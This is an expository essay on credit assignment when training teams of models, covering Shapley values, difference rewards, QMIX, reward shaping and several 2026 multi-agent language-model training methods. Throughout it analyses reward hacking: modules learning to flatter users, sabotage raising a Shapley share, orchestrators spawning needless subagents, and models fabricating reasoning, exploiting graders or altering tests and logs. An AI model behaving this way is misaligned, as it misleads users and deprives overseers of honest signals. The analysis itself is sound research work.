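One might expect a fair division of credit to be factored, but it needn't be. The Shapley value is the standard fair division. It gives equal shares to modules that contribute equally and nothing to a module that makes no difference, and the shares add up to the total score. For the first of two modules it is

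$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\, v(1) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big[v(1,2) - v(2)\big]$$

where *v*(1) is the score with module 1 alone, *v*(2) the score with module 2 alone, and *v*(1,2) the score with both.

Suppose the Searcher is module 1 and has two options. With action *a* it hands over only its documents. With action *b* it also attaches a draft answer. Without a Writer, the company would have to send customers whatever the Searcher produced, and a draft is much better than documents alone. But when there is a Writer, the draft sometimes misleads it.

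| | Action *a* | Action *b* |
|---|---|---|
| Score with the Searcher alone | 4 | 8 |
| Score with the Writer alone | 3 | 3 |
| Score with both | 10 | 9 |
| Searcher's Shapley value | 5.5 | 7 |
| Writer's Shapley value | 4.5 | 2 |
| Searcher's difference reward | 7 | 6 |

With *a*, the Searcher's Shapley value is half of 4 plus half of (10 − 3), or 5.5. With *b*, it is half of 8 plus half of (9 − 3), or 7. A Searcher that learns from its Shapley value will pick *b*, and the help desk's score will drop from 10 to 9. This happens because half of the Searcher's reward depends on how well it would do without the Writer, although it never works without the Writer in service. The difference reward leaves out that case and is higher for *a*.

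*Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame* (Yang, Mallick and colleagues, 2025), a theoretical paper without experiments, proposes using Shapley values to train teams of language models. It argues that sabotaging other agents shrinks the total to be divided, "so it does not increase one's own share". The example shows that sabotage can increase the saboteur's share. Action *b* cuts what the Writer adds to the Searcher's work from 6 points to 1. The total shrinks by 1, but the Searcher's share grows by 1.5.

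Difference rewards have the opposite weakness, in that they may not add up to the score. With action *a*, the Searcher would get 7 and the Writer 10 − 4 = 6, for a total of 13 when the score is 10. That would be a problem for a company dividing up money. In training, points are not a limited resource, and it matters more that each module ranks its actions correctly.

### How parasites broke the bucket brigade

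Holland's bucket brigade, in which simple rules pass credit to the rules that activated them, went wrong for a similar reason. *The Credit Assignment Problem* explains that because credit depended only on activation, parasitic rules could accumulate it by activating useful rules.

Suppose rule B does something valuable and each time passes 10 units of strength to rule A, whose message activates it. Now a new rule, P, starts to send the same message as A in the same situations. B would have acted anyway, so the system's results stay the same and P's difference reward would be zero. But B's 10 units are now split between the two rules, so P receives 5 each time and A receives half of what it did before. Since a rule's bid depends on its strength, A will bid less and may start to lose to worse rules. If it does, the whole system's results get worse.

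A more sophisticated rule might be able to determine which other rules deserve credit, but these rules were tiny fragments of a program, and assigning credit is hard even for something much larger. Some researchers stopped passing credit between rules altogether. They evolved entire sets of rules and judged each set by its overall performance, an approach that became known as the Pittsburgh style. This prevents parasitic rules from surviving by collecting credit they didn't earn, but individual rules no longer get their own feedback. In Wolpert and Tumer's terms, the Pittsburgh style gave up learnability to get a factored signal.

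*The Credit Assignment Problem* describes backpropagation, the usual way to train neural networks, as the correct version of what the bucket brigade was meant to do. Backpropagation also passes credit back along a chain, but it bases each part's credit on how a small change in that part would have changed the final error. A part gets no credit if changing it slightly would have made no difference.

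### QMIX, an allocator that keeps the order

A learned allocator can use backpropagation and have the right ranking built into its structure. The best-known example is QMIX, an algorithm for teams of agents that train together but later have to act separately. *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains how it works:

1. Each agent has a network that estimates a value, *Q_i*, for every action it could take, using only what that agent can observe.
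2. A mixing network takes the values of the actions that the agents chose and combines them into one number, *Q*_tot, an estimate of the team's total future reward.
3. Training compares *Q*_tot with the reward the team actually received plus the estimated value of the best next step, and adjusts all the networks together to reduce the error.

The agents have no rewards of their own. Each learns from the part of the error that backpropagation sends it through the mixing network, so the mixing network is in effect the reward allocator. The paper compares it to "a manager that coordinates learning". The mixing network can be discarded after training.

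The important restriction is that *Q*_tot may never fall when an agent's own value rises:

$$\frac{\partial Q_{\text{tot}}}{\partial Q_i} \ge 0 \quad \text{for every agent } i$$

QMIX enforces this by keeping every weight in the mixing network zero or positive. Separate networks compute these weights from the full state of the game, so an agent's value can count for a lot in one situation and very little in another, but never negatively. As a result, if each agent picks the action it values most, the team's joint action has the highest *Q*_tot. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, still teaches this design, using an absolute value in the code to keep the weights from going negative.

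In one test, the first of two agents chose which of two small games the pair would play. In the safe game, every outcome was worth 7. In the other, the outcomes were worth 0, 1, 1 and 8. An older method, which adds up the agents' values, estimated the best outcome of the second game at about 6.5, so it took the safe 7. QMIX estimated that outcome correctly and got 8.

The guarantee applies to *Q*_tot, however, which is only an estimate. Rashid, Farquhar and colleagues (2020) show in *Weighted QMIX* how inaccurate that estimate can be. In their example, two agents have three actions each. The team gets 8 if both choose their first action, −12 if only one does, and 0 if neither does. The first action is therefore the best or the worst depending on what the partner does, and a network that can't use negative weights can't represent that. Even when trained on the true payoffs, QMIX chooses a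 pair of actions that earns 0 and estimates the value of the best pair at −12. Raising that estimate would make several others wrong, and training counts every error equally. Rashid and colleagues solve this by giving more weight to errors on the better joint actions, and they prove that with suitable weights the method finds the best joint action whatever the payoffs.

This is an allocation error that comes from the shape of the network. Like the help desk's quick Searcher, it lowers the team's reward, which is how researchers can notice it. (Difference rewards might not rescue this team either. If neither agent is choosing its first action, whichever one switches alone brings the score down from 0 to −12.)

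By contrast, QMIX's mixing network can represent the help desk's ratings exactly, because a thorough search is rated above a quick one with either kind of Writer, and a flattering answer is rated above an accurate one with either kind of Searcher. If QMIX learned those ratings, it would choose a thorough search and a flattering answer.

### Bonuses that cancel out

Many allocators give modules extra rewards to help them learn faster, and these bonuses can change what the modules learn to do. Researchers in 1998 rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but didn't penalize it for riding away, so it rode in circles around its starting point. The lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) simplify this to a line of squares, where every move loses 1 point and reaching the goal earns 100. If each move forward also earns a bonus of 3, then one step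 forward and one step back gain 1 point in total, and the cyclist can repeat them forever without reaching the goal.

The remedy is to take the bonus back when the cyclist retreats. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved a general version of this. Give each state *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its potential, which can be any rough idea of how promising the state is. Whenever the learner moves from *s* to *s′*, add the bonus

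$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where γ is the discount applied to rewards that come one step later. The best policies with the bonus are then exactly the best policies without it. One way to see this is to add up the bonuses over a whole run. Each potential after the first comes in once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = -\,\Phi(s_0)$$

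The total depends only on the starting state, which the learner doesn't control. Difference rewards work for the same reason, since there too the added term is something the module can't influence. (If there is no discount, the proof also requires that every run ends in a final state with a potential of zero.)

Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of added bonus will change the best policy in some environment, so designers who know little about the environment can't safely use one. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) shows that even certain kinds of knowledge about how the environment behaves don't make other bonuses safe.

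A weaker version of the theorem holds with several learners. *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2011) shows that the bonuses preserve the set of Nash equilibria, the situations in which no agent gains by changing its behaviour alone. The bonuses can still affect which equilibrium the agents end up in. In the game with payoffs of 8, −12 and 0, both the 8 and the 0 are equilibria, so a bonus that leaves the set unchanged could still decide whether the agents get 8 or 0.

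That can be useful if the designers know the problem well. *Potential-Based Difference Rewards for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Devlin, Yliniemi and colleagues, 2014) combined such bonuses with difference rewards. In tests, agents learned up to 23.8 times faster than with difference rewards alone, or reached results up to 196% better. But the gains came from what the researchers already knew about the tasks, and supplying that knowledge is part of specification.

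Most learned rewards don't have the required form. Zheng and colleagues, for example, let their reward networks depend on the agent's entire history and didn't restrict them to differences in potential. The theorem doesn't rule out such a reward leading agents away from the extrinsic reward. Only the outer training loop prevents this, and only to the extent that the training succeeds.

### What a faithful allocator passes on

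Premise 3 holds for an allocator that gives every module a factored difference reward, but it needs one refinement. Write the rating as the true value *V* plus an error *E*. When a module switches from one action to another, its reward changes by

$$\Delta g_i = \Delta V + \Delta E$$

If the Writer switches from accurate to flattering while the Searcher is thorough, the true value falls by 6 and the error rises by 7, from −2 to +5. The Writer's reward therefore rises by 1, the same amount as the rating.

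If an error is the same whatever the module does, Δ*E* is zero and the error doesn't affect what the module learns. For example, neither module will learn anything wrong if customers give lower ratings on Mondays or rate every answer two points too generously. A module's learning is distorted only by errors that its own behaviour can cause, such as overly high ratings for flattering answers.

An unfaithful allocator might do better by luck. Suppose it mistakenly rewards the Writer for accuracy. The help desk then gets a rating of 8 and a true value of 10, the best outcome in the table. But if the company trains the allocator on ratings, this counts as a mistake because a rating of 9 was possible, and further training will tend to correct it. The company could prevent that by fixing the reward for accuracy, but it would then be specifying the Writer's objective by hand, which the allocator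 was supposed to make unnecessary.

Poor credit assignment can hide a bad signal in much the same way. Under a noisy shared score, a one-point rating difference may be too small for the Writer to detect, so the Writer might stay accurate for a long time. A good difference reward removes the noise, so the Writer learns to flatter sooner.

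## What is still written by hand in systems that learn to assign credit?

In 2026, several research groups trained teams of language models that work much like the help desk. Different agents search, plan or write, and the team gets one result. The groups' papers give enough detail to show what people had to supply. Of the five systems discussed here, only one learns from its results how to divide credit. The others use a prompted judge or a formula, or are designed so that there is no credit to divide.

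### Kimi K2.5 trains only the orchestrator

Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, can work as a swarm. One copy of the model, the orchestrator, splits a task into subtasks, creates subagents that work on them in parallel, and combines their results. According to Kimi's announcement, a swarm can have up to 100 subagents, and nobody defines their roles in advance.

According to the technical report *Kimi K2.5* (2026), Moonshot trains the orchestrator but freezes the subagents, which are copies of an earlier version of the model. It does this to avoid the credit assignment problem, since the final answer alone doesn't show which subagents did well. Moonshot treats the subagents' output as part of the orchestrator's environment, like a web page it has read. Because only the orchestrator learns, the system needs no allocator.

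That learner's reward still took some work to design. For a task *x* and a solution *y*, it is

$$r_{\text{PARL}}(x,y) = \lambda_1\, r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2\, r_{\text{finish}} + r_{\text{perf}}(x,y)$$

The last term scores the solution. The first pays the orchestrator for creating subagents, and the second pays it for subtasks that the subagents complete. Moonshot added the first term because the orchestrator otherwise tends to settle into doing everything itself, and so never explores ways of working in parallel. But paying for subagents invites specification gaming, because the orchestrator can create a crowd of them without dividing the task in any sensible way. Moonshot added the second term to prevent this. (An orchestrator could presumably still collect both payments by handing out trivially easy subtasks.)

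As a safeguard, Moonshot lowers the weights λ₁ and λ₂ to zero during training, so that training ends on the intended reward, which depends only on the solution. Unlike the bonuses of Ng and colleagues, which cancel out over a run, the helper terms change what the orchestrator should do while they last. Behavior learned in the earlier stages may still affect the orchestrator's final strategy.

Moonshot also limits the number of steps in a run, and counts them in a way that favours parallel work:

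$$\text{CriticalSteps} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Big( S_{\text{main}}^{(t)} + \max_i S_{\text{sub},i}^{(t)} \Big)$$

In each stage *t*, the count includes the orchestrator's own steps, usually one, and the steps of the slowest subagent. If the orchestrator starts three subagents that need 10, 12 and 40 steps, the count is 1 + 40 = 41. Adding a fourth subagent for a minor job won't lower the count, but splitting the 40-step job between two subagents that need 20 steps each will lower it to 21.

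The training tasks are also part of the specification. Moonshot wrote prompts that a single agent would struggle to complete within its limits, such as searches across many independent sources. The prompts contain no instruction to work in parallel, but people chose tasks on which parallel work helps.

The term *r*_perf also covers several kinds of reward. When a task has a checkable answer, Moonshot applies a rule. For open-ended tasks, it uses language models to grade the output on qualities such as helpfulness, appropriate level of detail and visual appearance. It wrote several alternative rubrics for these graders, partly to make them harder to game. It also wrote reward functions for tasks with images, including one for counting objects and another for reading text.

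The orchestrator learns from this whether, when and how to split a task. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, the swarm scored 78.4%, compared with 60.6% for a single agent and 74.9% for a single agent that clears out old search results when it runs short of space. The swarm was up to 4.5 times faster in broad searches. These results compare a swarm with a single agent, so they don't show how much the two helper terms contributed.

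### A judge for each subagent's report

Frozen subagents can't get better at their own jobs. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Coordination*, train the subagents together with the main agent, using a method called LEAD-RL. A single model plays both roles under different instructions. Training works as follows:

1. The model attempts each question four times. In each attempt, the main agent can send written briefs to as many as 16 subagents, which search separately and return reports.
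2. A judge compares the final answer with a reference answer. The team's reward is 1 if they match and 0 if they don't.
3. The method turns this reward into an advantage, *A*, which measures how much better the attempt went than the average of the four.
4. The main agent learns from *A* directly. For each subagent, a judge first labels the report as helpful, neutral or harmful.
5. The label determines whether the team's advantage passes through a gate to the subagent:

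$$A_{\text{subagent}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the report is helpful and } A < 0 \\ 0 & \text{if the report is harmful and } A > 0 \\ A & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose an attempt fails with an advantage of −0.6. A subagent that correctly ruled out a wrong candidate would get −0.6 under shared credit, but the gate changes this to 0. In a successful attempt, the gate withholds credit from a subagent that confidently backed a wrong candidate. Another weight, which falls from 0.4 to 0.2 during training, controls how much the subagents' results count relative to the main agent's.

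The gate can cancel credit but can't create it. A good report in a failed attempt gets no penalty, but it gets no reward either. If all four attempts fail, every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing even from an excellent report.

The judge in both steps is DeepSeek V4 Pro, an outside language model that follows a prompt and isn't trained to divide credit better. When it labels a report, its input includes the question, the reference answer, the brief, the report and the evidence that the subagent's tools returned, but not the main agent's answer. Under the rubric, a report can be helpful without containing the answer if it provides good evidence against a plausible alternative. An unsupported guess is neutral even if it is right. A report is harmful only if it makes a seriously misleading claim, and a search that found nothing doesn't count as one. The judge also gives a confidence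 score, and any helpful or harmful label with a score below 0.8 becomes neutral.

This rubric is close to an objective for the subagents. Someone rewarding the help desk's Searcher by hand would have to write down much the same criteria for a useful report. But the rubric can be less exact. It only has to be right about the clear cases, because the subagent's reward falls back on the team's result when the rubric doesn't give a clear answer.

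Wu and colleagues compared four versions of the same model on BrowseComp. The first was trained only to imitate examples, and the other three started from it and were trained further with reinforcement learning.

| Training | Correct answers | Critical steps per question | Reports labelled helpful | Reports labelled harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 72.50% | 403.4 | 27.1% | 12.9% |
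| Main agent only, subagents frozen | 70.39% | 421.8 | 27.4% | 11.2% |
| Both roles, shared credit | 71.00% | 323.3 | 21.2% | 13.8% |
| Both roles, gated credit (LEAD-RL) | 73.49% | 244.2 | 31.5% | 9.9% |

Gated credit gave 2.49 percentage points more accuracy than shared credit, and its critical path, measured much as in Kimi K2.5, was 24.5% shorter. But part of the accuracy gap arose because training with shared credit made the model worse. LEAD-RL finished only one point above the version it started from. The underlying model scored 58.0% before any of this training, so most of the improvement came from examples, which people also supply.

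The drop in steps is more impressive, since nothing in the reward favours speed. Wu and colleagues suggest that the main agent repeats fewer searches when the reports it receives are more reliable, though they didn't measure this directly. The LEAD-RL run was also longer, with 60 recorded updates compared with 34 for shared credit. But after 30 updates, the two had nearly the same accuracy on their training questions, and LEAD-RL was already using 41.5% fewer critical steps.

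DeepSeek V4 Pro also marked the answers in the final test. If it consistently accepted some kind of wrong answer, the model being trained could learn to give such answers and get a higher test score. The risk is probably small when the judge only compares a short answer with a reference, but it would be larger if the judge had to assess the quality of answers without one.

### A market that learns its prices

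In the market of Qi and colleagues, agents changed their instructions but not their weights. In *Learning Self-Orchestration in Decentralized Agent Swarms*, Xu, Qi and colleagues (2026) train the models themselves. They call this market-based post-training, and it has no central coordinator. At each turn, every agent bids a share of its income, and the highest bidder acts and passes that share back to the agent that acted before it.

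The payments take place at the end of an episode, starting from the last turn. The income *I_t* of the agent that acts at turn *t* is the environment's reward for that turn, *r_t*, plus the share that the next agent passes back:

$$I_t = r_t + b_{t+1} I_{t+1}$$

After the last turn there is no further income, so the sum starts from zero. The agent's own winning bid, *b_t*, determines how much it passes back in turn, and it learns from the amount *K_t* that it keeps:

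$$K_t = I_t - b_t I_t$$

One test task is to make an iron pickaxe in the video game Minecraft, starting with nothing. Suppose the Miner digs up iron ore, earning 4 points with a bid of 0.4, and on the final turn the Smith smelts it, earning 10 points with a bid of 0.8. The Smith keeps 2 points and passes back 8. The Miner then has 12 points and keeps 7.2, which is more than the 4 it earned from the game, because the Smith needed the ore. Holland's rules had to repeat a sequence many times before credit reached the early steps, but here credit travels all the way back after a single episode.

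The agents also learn how to bid. For a turn that two agents bid for, the method restores the saved game state, has the winner bid again until its bid is below the runner-up's, and lets the runner-up act instead. It plays both versions to the end and adds up the game's rewards from that turn on. The original winner then learns to prefer whichever of its bids led to the higher total. This resembles a difference reward, since only one bid changes and the comparison uses the whole team's score.

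So the market learns how to divide credit by learning its prices, and it is the only one of the five systems that does. But the reward it divides is quite elaborate. Xu and colleagues set a point value and a limit for each of twelve kinds of event. Each of the first four logs earns 1 point, each of the first three pieces of iron ore 4, a stone pickaxe 20, the iron pickaxe 30, and so on up to a maximum of 140.

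These prices already include targets for each agent. Logs, the Logger's speciality, are worth at most 4 points in total. Cobblestone and iron ore, which the Miner digs up, are worth 24, and the Smith's crafting and smelting are worth the other 112. The market lets the Logger earn more than 4 points, because later agents pay for what its logs make possible. People still had to decide that logs earn points, although they didn't have to work out how much a log contributes to a pickaxe.

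The designers also decided which verbs each agent may use, wrote the rules of crafting into the prompt, and defined five bid levels. For example, an agent should bid 0 if its actions can't help and 0.8 if the team can't proceed without it. Before the market opened, each agent had learned its role from examples, and Claude Sonnet 5 had produced all 4,791 of those for the crafting task.

In worlds it had not seen, the trained team averaged 41.5 out of 140, compared with 20.3 for a single agent with the same amount of training compute. An iron pickaxe requires nearly all the other steps first, so with an average this low, most runs must have ended without one. The team also did better at steering a robot through a house, and answered 21% of a set of research questions correctly, compared with 9% for the single agent.

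To test whether learned credit made the difference, Xu and colleagues replaced the bids with random numbers when dividing credit, but left the auction and the training of bids unchanged. With the same amount of compute, the team reached about 31 points in training instead of about 42, losing roughly half of the market's lead over a single agent. Random credit still has some value, since an agent keeps some share of whatever follows its action. When the agents took turns in a fixed order, without any market, the team reached only about 15.

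Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs reliable rewards from outside, and that they haven't tried it where the quality of a result is a matter of opinion. The method also needs to restart from a saved state. That is easy in Minecraft, but at the help desk, the company can't take a customer back to the middle of a conversation and let the other module answer her.

### SHARP leaves out one worker at a time

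SHARP, the method in *Who Deserves the Reward?*, uses a formula to divide credit. A planner splits up a question and workers use search tools to answer the parts. As in LEAD-RL, one model plays every role. Agent *m* receives a weighted sum of three rewards:

$$\bar R_m = \alpha R^{\text{b}} + \beta R_m^{\text{mc}} + \gamma R_m^{\text{tool}}$$

The first is 1 for every agent if the final answer is right and 0 if it's wrong. The second is the agent's own credit. The third is the average quality of the agent's tool calls, meaning whether they were valid and could run.

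To calculate a worker's credit, the method masks that worker's part of the run, keeps everything else as it was, and scores the answer again:

$$\text{credit}_m = R_{\text{acc}}(\tau) - R_{\text{acc}}(\tau^{\setminus m})$$

Here *τ* is the record of the run and *τ*^∖*m* is the same record without worker *m*. This is a difference reward, although the paper presents it as an approximation to the Shapley value. The difference reward has an advantage, since a true Shapley value can reward a worker for how well it would do without its teammates.

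The planner needs a separate rule, because a run without a planner has no subtasks. SHARP gives it the average of its workers' credits, with negative credits counted as zero, multiplied by another weight. This rule can conflict with good planning. Suppose two workers independently find the decisive fact. Masking either one leaves the answer right, so both workers and the planner get zero credit. The planner would have received more credit if it had relied on just one of those workers, although a second source makes the answer safer.

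The tool reward has a similar weakness. A worker that makes no tool calls scores zero on it, but one that makes a single valid but pointless call can score well. How much this matters depends on the three weights, which the researchers have to choose.

SHARP averaged 32.56 on four sets of questions, compared with 30.81 for MATPO, a similar system with shared credit. On one of the four, MATPO scored 47.00. Adding individual credit raised this to 47.60 for the planner alone, 48.00 for the workers alone, and 50.76 for both. Individual credit seems to help most when every role receives it, although the average gain over shared credit across all four sets was under two points.

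The credits may explain why the gain isn't larger. Even after training with SHARP, only 12.96% of the workers had a positive credit and 4.40% a negative one. The other 83% or so made no difference to whether the answer was right. In those cases the formula provides no information about the worker, so the worker has to learn from the shared score and the tool reward.

### Why AEL keeps uniform credit

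More precise credit isn't always better. *AEL* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026), by a different group from the one behind the market, keeps the language model frozen while the system around it learns. That system consists of a planner, a set of tools and a memory of earlier episodes. In the main version, a simple learning rule chooses among five ways of using the memory, from ignoring it to retrieving as much as possible. The rule estimates how well each way has worked and how uncertain that estimate is. It usually picks the most promising one but sometimes tries the others.

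After each episode, the rule receives a score between 0 and 1 for the outcome. Versions of AEL that also learn which planner and tools to use can give every part this same score, which is called uniform credit. Two alternatives gave worse results than uniform credit. One combined several estimates of each part's contribution, including Shapley values, and the other used a language model to assign credit.

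Their explanation is that the task is noisy and mistakes in attribution build up. One of their two tests is managing a portfolio of ten shares, whose prices move for many reasons unrelated to the agent. Suppose the credit method attributes a loss to a good forecasting tool when the market caused it. The agent will then use the tool less often and collect less of the evidence that could correct the mistake. Uniform credit is less informative, but it doesn't add errors of its own to the noise.

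AEL also had little credit to divide. Letting it learn which planner or tools to use made its results worse, so the main version holds both fixed and rewards only the choice of how to use memory. Like Kimi K2.5, AEL mostly avoids the allocation problem by limiting which parts learn.

AEL can still add methods that nobody wrote by hand. When all its existing methods for using memory do badly, a language model reviews recent episodes and can propose a new one. In one run, the model's diagnosis was that memories from a rising market were misleading in a volatile one, and it generated a method that retrieves only memories from similar conditions. The average reward then rose from 0.19 to 0.38. But people had supplied the first five methods, set the threshold for adding another and defined what counts as a good outcome.

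On the portfolio task, AEL had a Sharpe ratio (a measure of return relative to risk) of 2.13, compared with 1.37 for the best earlier self-improving method. The test covered only 28 episodes, so it isn't strong evidence about investing. The finding about credit is more relevant here because it means people have to check whether an allocator helps at all, which requires a trustworthy top-level signal.

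### When the evaluator accepts a cheat

Each of these systems needs some way to decide whether a result was good, and a mistake in that decision can spread. Suppose the judge in the market's research task wrongly accepts an answer that one agent made up. That agent passes a share of the reward back to the agents that acted before it, so they also learn from an undeserved success. In LEAD-RL and SHARP, one model plays every role, so a cheat accepted in one role changes the model used in all of them.

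Accepting one cheat can do more harm than one undeserved reward, because agents might copy a cheat they have seen a teammate make. An allocator that gave the cheat a low module reward might discourage the cheater in later training, but by then the others would already have seen the cheat.

Designers also decide how much agents can see of one another's work. LEAD-RL's subagents search separately and report only to the main agent. In the market's research task, all three agents read the same conversation, so if one cheated, the others could see it. Both arrangements are part of the specification, though not of the reward, because they limit what the system may do.

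### Is the list shorter than one objective per module?

The table lists the main things people wrote or chose for each system. It counts roles rather than individual agents, because a swarm may create dozens of subagents with the same role.

| System | What divides the credit | Roles that learn | Written or chosen by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | Nothing, as there is one learner | 1 | Rules and rubrics for a good solution; two helper terms and their phasing-out; step limit; training tasks |
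| LEAD-RL | A prompted judge | 2 | Reference answers; rubric for reports; 0.8 threshold; weight of the subagents' learning |
| Market-based post-training | Bids that the agents learn | 3 | Task reward, with twelve prices in Minecraft; roles and permitted actions; payment rule and bid levels; examples for each role |
| SHARP | A formula | 2 | Check of the final answer; score for tool calls; separate rule for the planner; weights |
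| AEL | Nothing in the main version | 1 | Outcome score; first five ways of using memory; threshold for adding another; fixed planner and tools |

No system in the table removes the need for specification, and these lists are no shorter than a list of one objective per role would be. Kimi K2.5 has a single role that learns, and its reward has three terms. LEAD-RL and SHARP have two roles each, and their designers wrote at least as many separate items as two objectives would have needed. In Minecraft, three agents needed twelve values set by hand.

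The lists are much shorter than they would be with one objective per agent. Nobody could write separate objectives for 100 subagents whose tasks the orchestrator invents during the run. In LEAD-RL, one rubric covers up to 16 subagents and would cover more without changes. The allocator is only part of the reason, because those subagents share a role. Designers could have written a single objective for that role, such as returning accurate and well-supported reports, and reused it just as often.

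The market's research task is the best example of a learned allocator reducing what people have to specify by hand. One agent can only search, another can only open pages, and the third can only find text within a page. All three learned only from whether the final answer matched the reference. Nobody had to define a good search or decide how much credit opening the right page should earn.

Even so, that one check relied on a lot of earlier work. Each of the 5,000 training questions came with a reference answer from an existing dataset, and the agents had first learned their roles from 568 example turns. The researchers got both with little effort because others had already produced them. The help desk's questions have no answer key, so the company would have to write one or find some other way to tell good answers from bad.

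## Is one top-level signal easier to specify than many module objectives?

According to premise 4 of the argument that specification has only moved, writing a good score for the help desk's answers is as hard as writing separate objectives for the Searcher and the Writer. The number of objectives doesn't settle whether this is true, because one hard objective can take longer to write than two easy ones.

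### The case for an easier signal

A manager at the company may not know how to rank search results, but she can use the returns policy to tell whether the customer got the right answer about the kettle. Jan Leike's 2018 research agenda at DeepMind relied on the same difference between doing a task and judging the result. As the Alignment Newsletter summarizes it, a system learns a reward from people's evaluations of outcomes while it learns how to act, and it can surpass human performance at tasks where evaluating is easier than demonstrating. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives a more ambitious example, in which a designer who doesn't know how to cure cancer could still reward an AI system for curing it.

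Writing module objectives also requires knowing how each module affects the final answer, which writing an overall score doesn't. To write the Searcher's objective, the company has to know both what it wants to tell customers and how documents affect the Writer's answers. It can know exactly what a good answer is and still misjudge how documents contribute to one. The developers who trained retrieval modules on relevance labels, as Chen and colleagues describe, were right to want accurate answers but wrong about how to get them.

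Module objectives can also conflict. If the company rewards the Searcher for finding everything relevant and the Writer for keeping answers short, the Writer has to discard most of what the Searcher finds. Any two objectives can clash like this, so a system with *n* modules has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs to check, which is one pair at the help desk and 45 in a system with ten modules. With an overall score, the company still has to weigh thoroughness against brevity, but only once, and it doesn't have to reconsider the weights each time it adds a module.

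### Short rules for complicated values

Instructions for finding out what people want could be far shorter than a description of what they want. If so, a top-level signal might be much easier to write than the complexity of human wants suggests.

*Complexity of value*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, argues that an AI system that has to act well without further information from people would need preferences with high algorithmic complexity. This means that even the shortest program that produces those preferences would be long. As evidence, the article quotes the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that many cultures value for their own sake, including health, knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom, peace and adventure. None of these seems to reduce to the others. A system that cared only about happiness might give people more freedom as long as this made them happier,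 but if it were powerful enough, it could do better by its own standard with a large number of brains set to maximum happiness.

Arbital adds that values may be fragile. If a full definition of a good life took 1,000 bytes, a system given 950 of them might achieve none of the value rather than 95% of it. The missing part might be the requirement that someone is conscious to experience that life.

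The thesis rules out only solutions that are both simple and direct. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Meta-rules for (narrow) value learning are still unsolved*, therefore separates the complexity of values from the complexity of learning them. Object-level complexity is the length of the shortest full specification of what people want, and meta-level complexity is the length of the shortest program that would get an advanced AI system to learn what people want. Meta-level complexity could be small even if object-level complexity is huge, because the information is already in people's heads. Similarly, "ask a Finn" is a short instruction for translating into Finnish, although Finnish isn't a simple language.

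At the help desk, the short rule might be to reward answers that the customer would still approve of if she knew all the facts. This rule covers kettles, warranties and products the company doesn't sell yet.

A computer can't follow that line, however, and Yudkowsky concluded in 2017 that nobody had proposed a satisfactory rule of this kind, even in principle. The rule has to read people's wishes from some signal, such as a button they press when something goes wrong. A capable system could gain by tampering with the signal, and people may not notice a problem until it is too late. Learning the rule itself from feedback has similar problems. Someone has to signal which rules are right, and a learned rule may work in testing and fail later. Yudkowsky's example is the rule that something good has just happened if people smile. He saw no strong reason to think that the rule must be complex for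 limited tasks, such as making one strawberry and then stopping. A short specification might therefore exist, but designers would still have to find it.

A short rule can also need a lot of data. If the company's rule works by asking customers about ten thousand cases, their answers are part of the specification. The company saves work only if the rule needs fewer answers than a direct description would, or if it can use information people have already produced for other reasons.

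In the comments under the Arbital article, one reader doubts that degrees of complexity matter much. This reader cares more about whether people are ready to commit irrevocably to one specification, and thinks they wouldn't be ready even if everyone wanted only as much diamond as possible. The reply is that the difficulty of simpler requests matters in practice, such as getting a system to paint all the cars pink without filling the galaxies with pink cars. The company is in an easier position than either of them had in mind, because it can change its score next month if someone notices that the answers are getting worse.

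### One signal under pressure

A top-level signal has to hold up under more optimization than a module objective does, because every module is trained to increase it. An error in the shared signal affects all the modules, while an error in a separate objective mostly affects the module that learns from it. For example, a hand-written objective that rewarded the Writer for accuracy would have kept it from learning to flatter, even if the company had kept training the Searcher with customer ratings.

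*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) offers a hypothesis about why such errors get worse as training continues. Developers compress many-sided goals, such as truthfulness, tone and safety, into a single number, so quite different behaviors can get the same score. A valid proof and a fabricated argument may look equally good to a flawed evaluator, and training then favors whichever is easier to produce. Evaluators and models also adapt to each other during training, and often end up with shared blind spots instead of removing them.

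The survey describes how specification gaming can escalate as models improve. At first a model exaggerates surface features that graders tend to like, such as length or politeness. Later it may make up the reasoning behind an answer, or exploit the biases of the model that grades it. A model with access to the tests or the logs may eventually change them.

The company could make its signal harder to game by measuring several things, such as accuracy, ratings and how many customers come back with the same problem. But then it has to define each measure and decide how much it counts, which is the sort of work the allocator was supposed to save. What designers call one signal often combines several smaller ones, as the reward for Kimi K2.5's orchestrator does.

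### When the parts are easier to check than the whole

The argument from easy checking works better for some tasks than for others. The Alignment Newsletter notes that people often find outcomes hard to evaluate. Leike's answer was recursive reward modeling, in which simpler agents trained in the same way help people evaluate the results of harder tasks. This could make the top-level signal more reliable, but it adds signals because people also have to evaluate the simpler agents' work.

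Automatic checks avoid this where they exist. A program can run tests on code or compare a number with the known solution. Wang and colleagues point out that such checks are narrow because they reward only the final answer. A model can therefore be rewarded for guessing correctly and inventing the reasoning.

Suppose a customer asks whether the warranty covers a kettle used in a café. If the help desk wrongly says it does, she will be pleased, and no one may notice the mistake until the kettle breaks two years later. The company can't wait that long to train an allocator, but it can immediately check whether the Searcher found the current warranty and whether the Writer's answer agrees with its terms. An expert could grade the whole answer instead, but would do so by making the same two checks.

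Premise 4 understates the difficulty for questions like this one, because the module objectives are easier to get right than a score based on results. It probably overstates the difficulty for the question about returning a kettle, where the manager only needs to glance at the policy.

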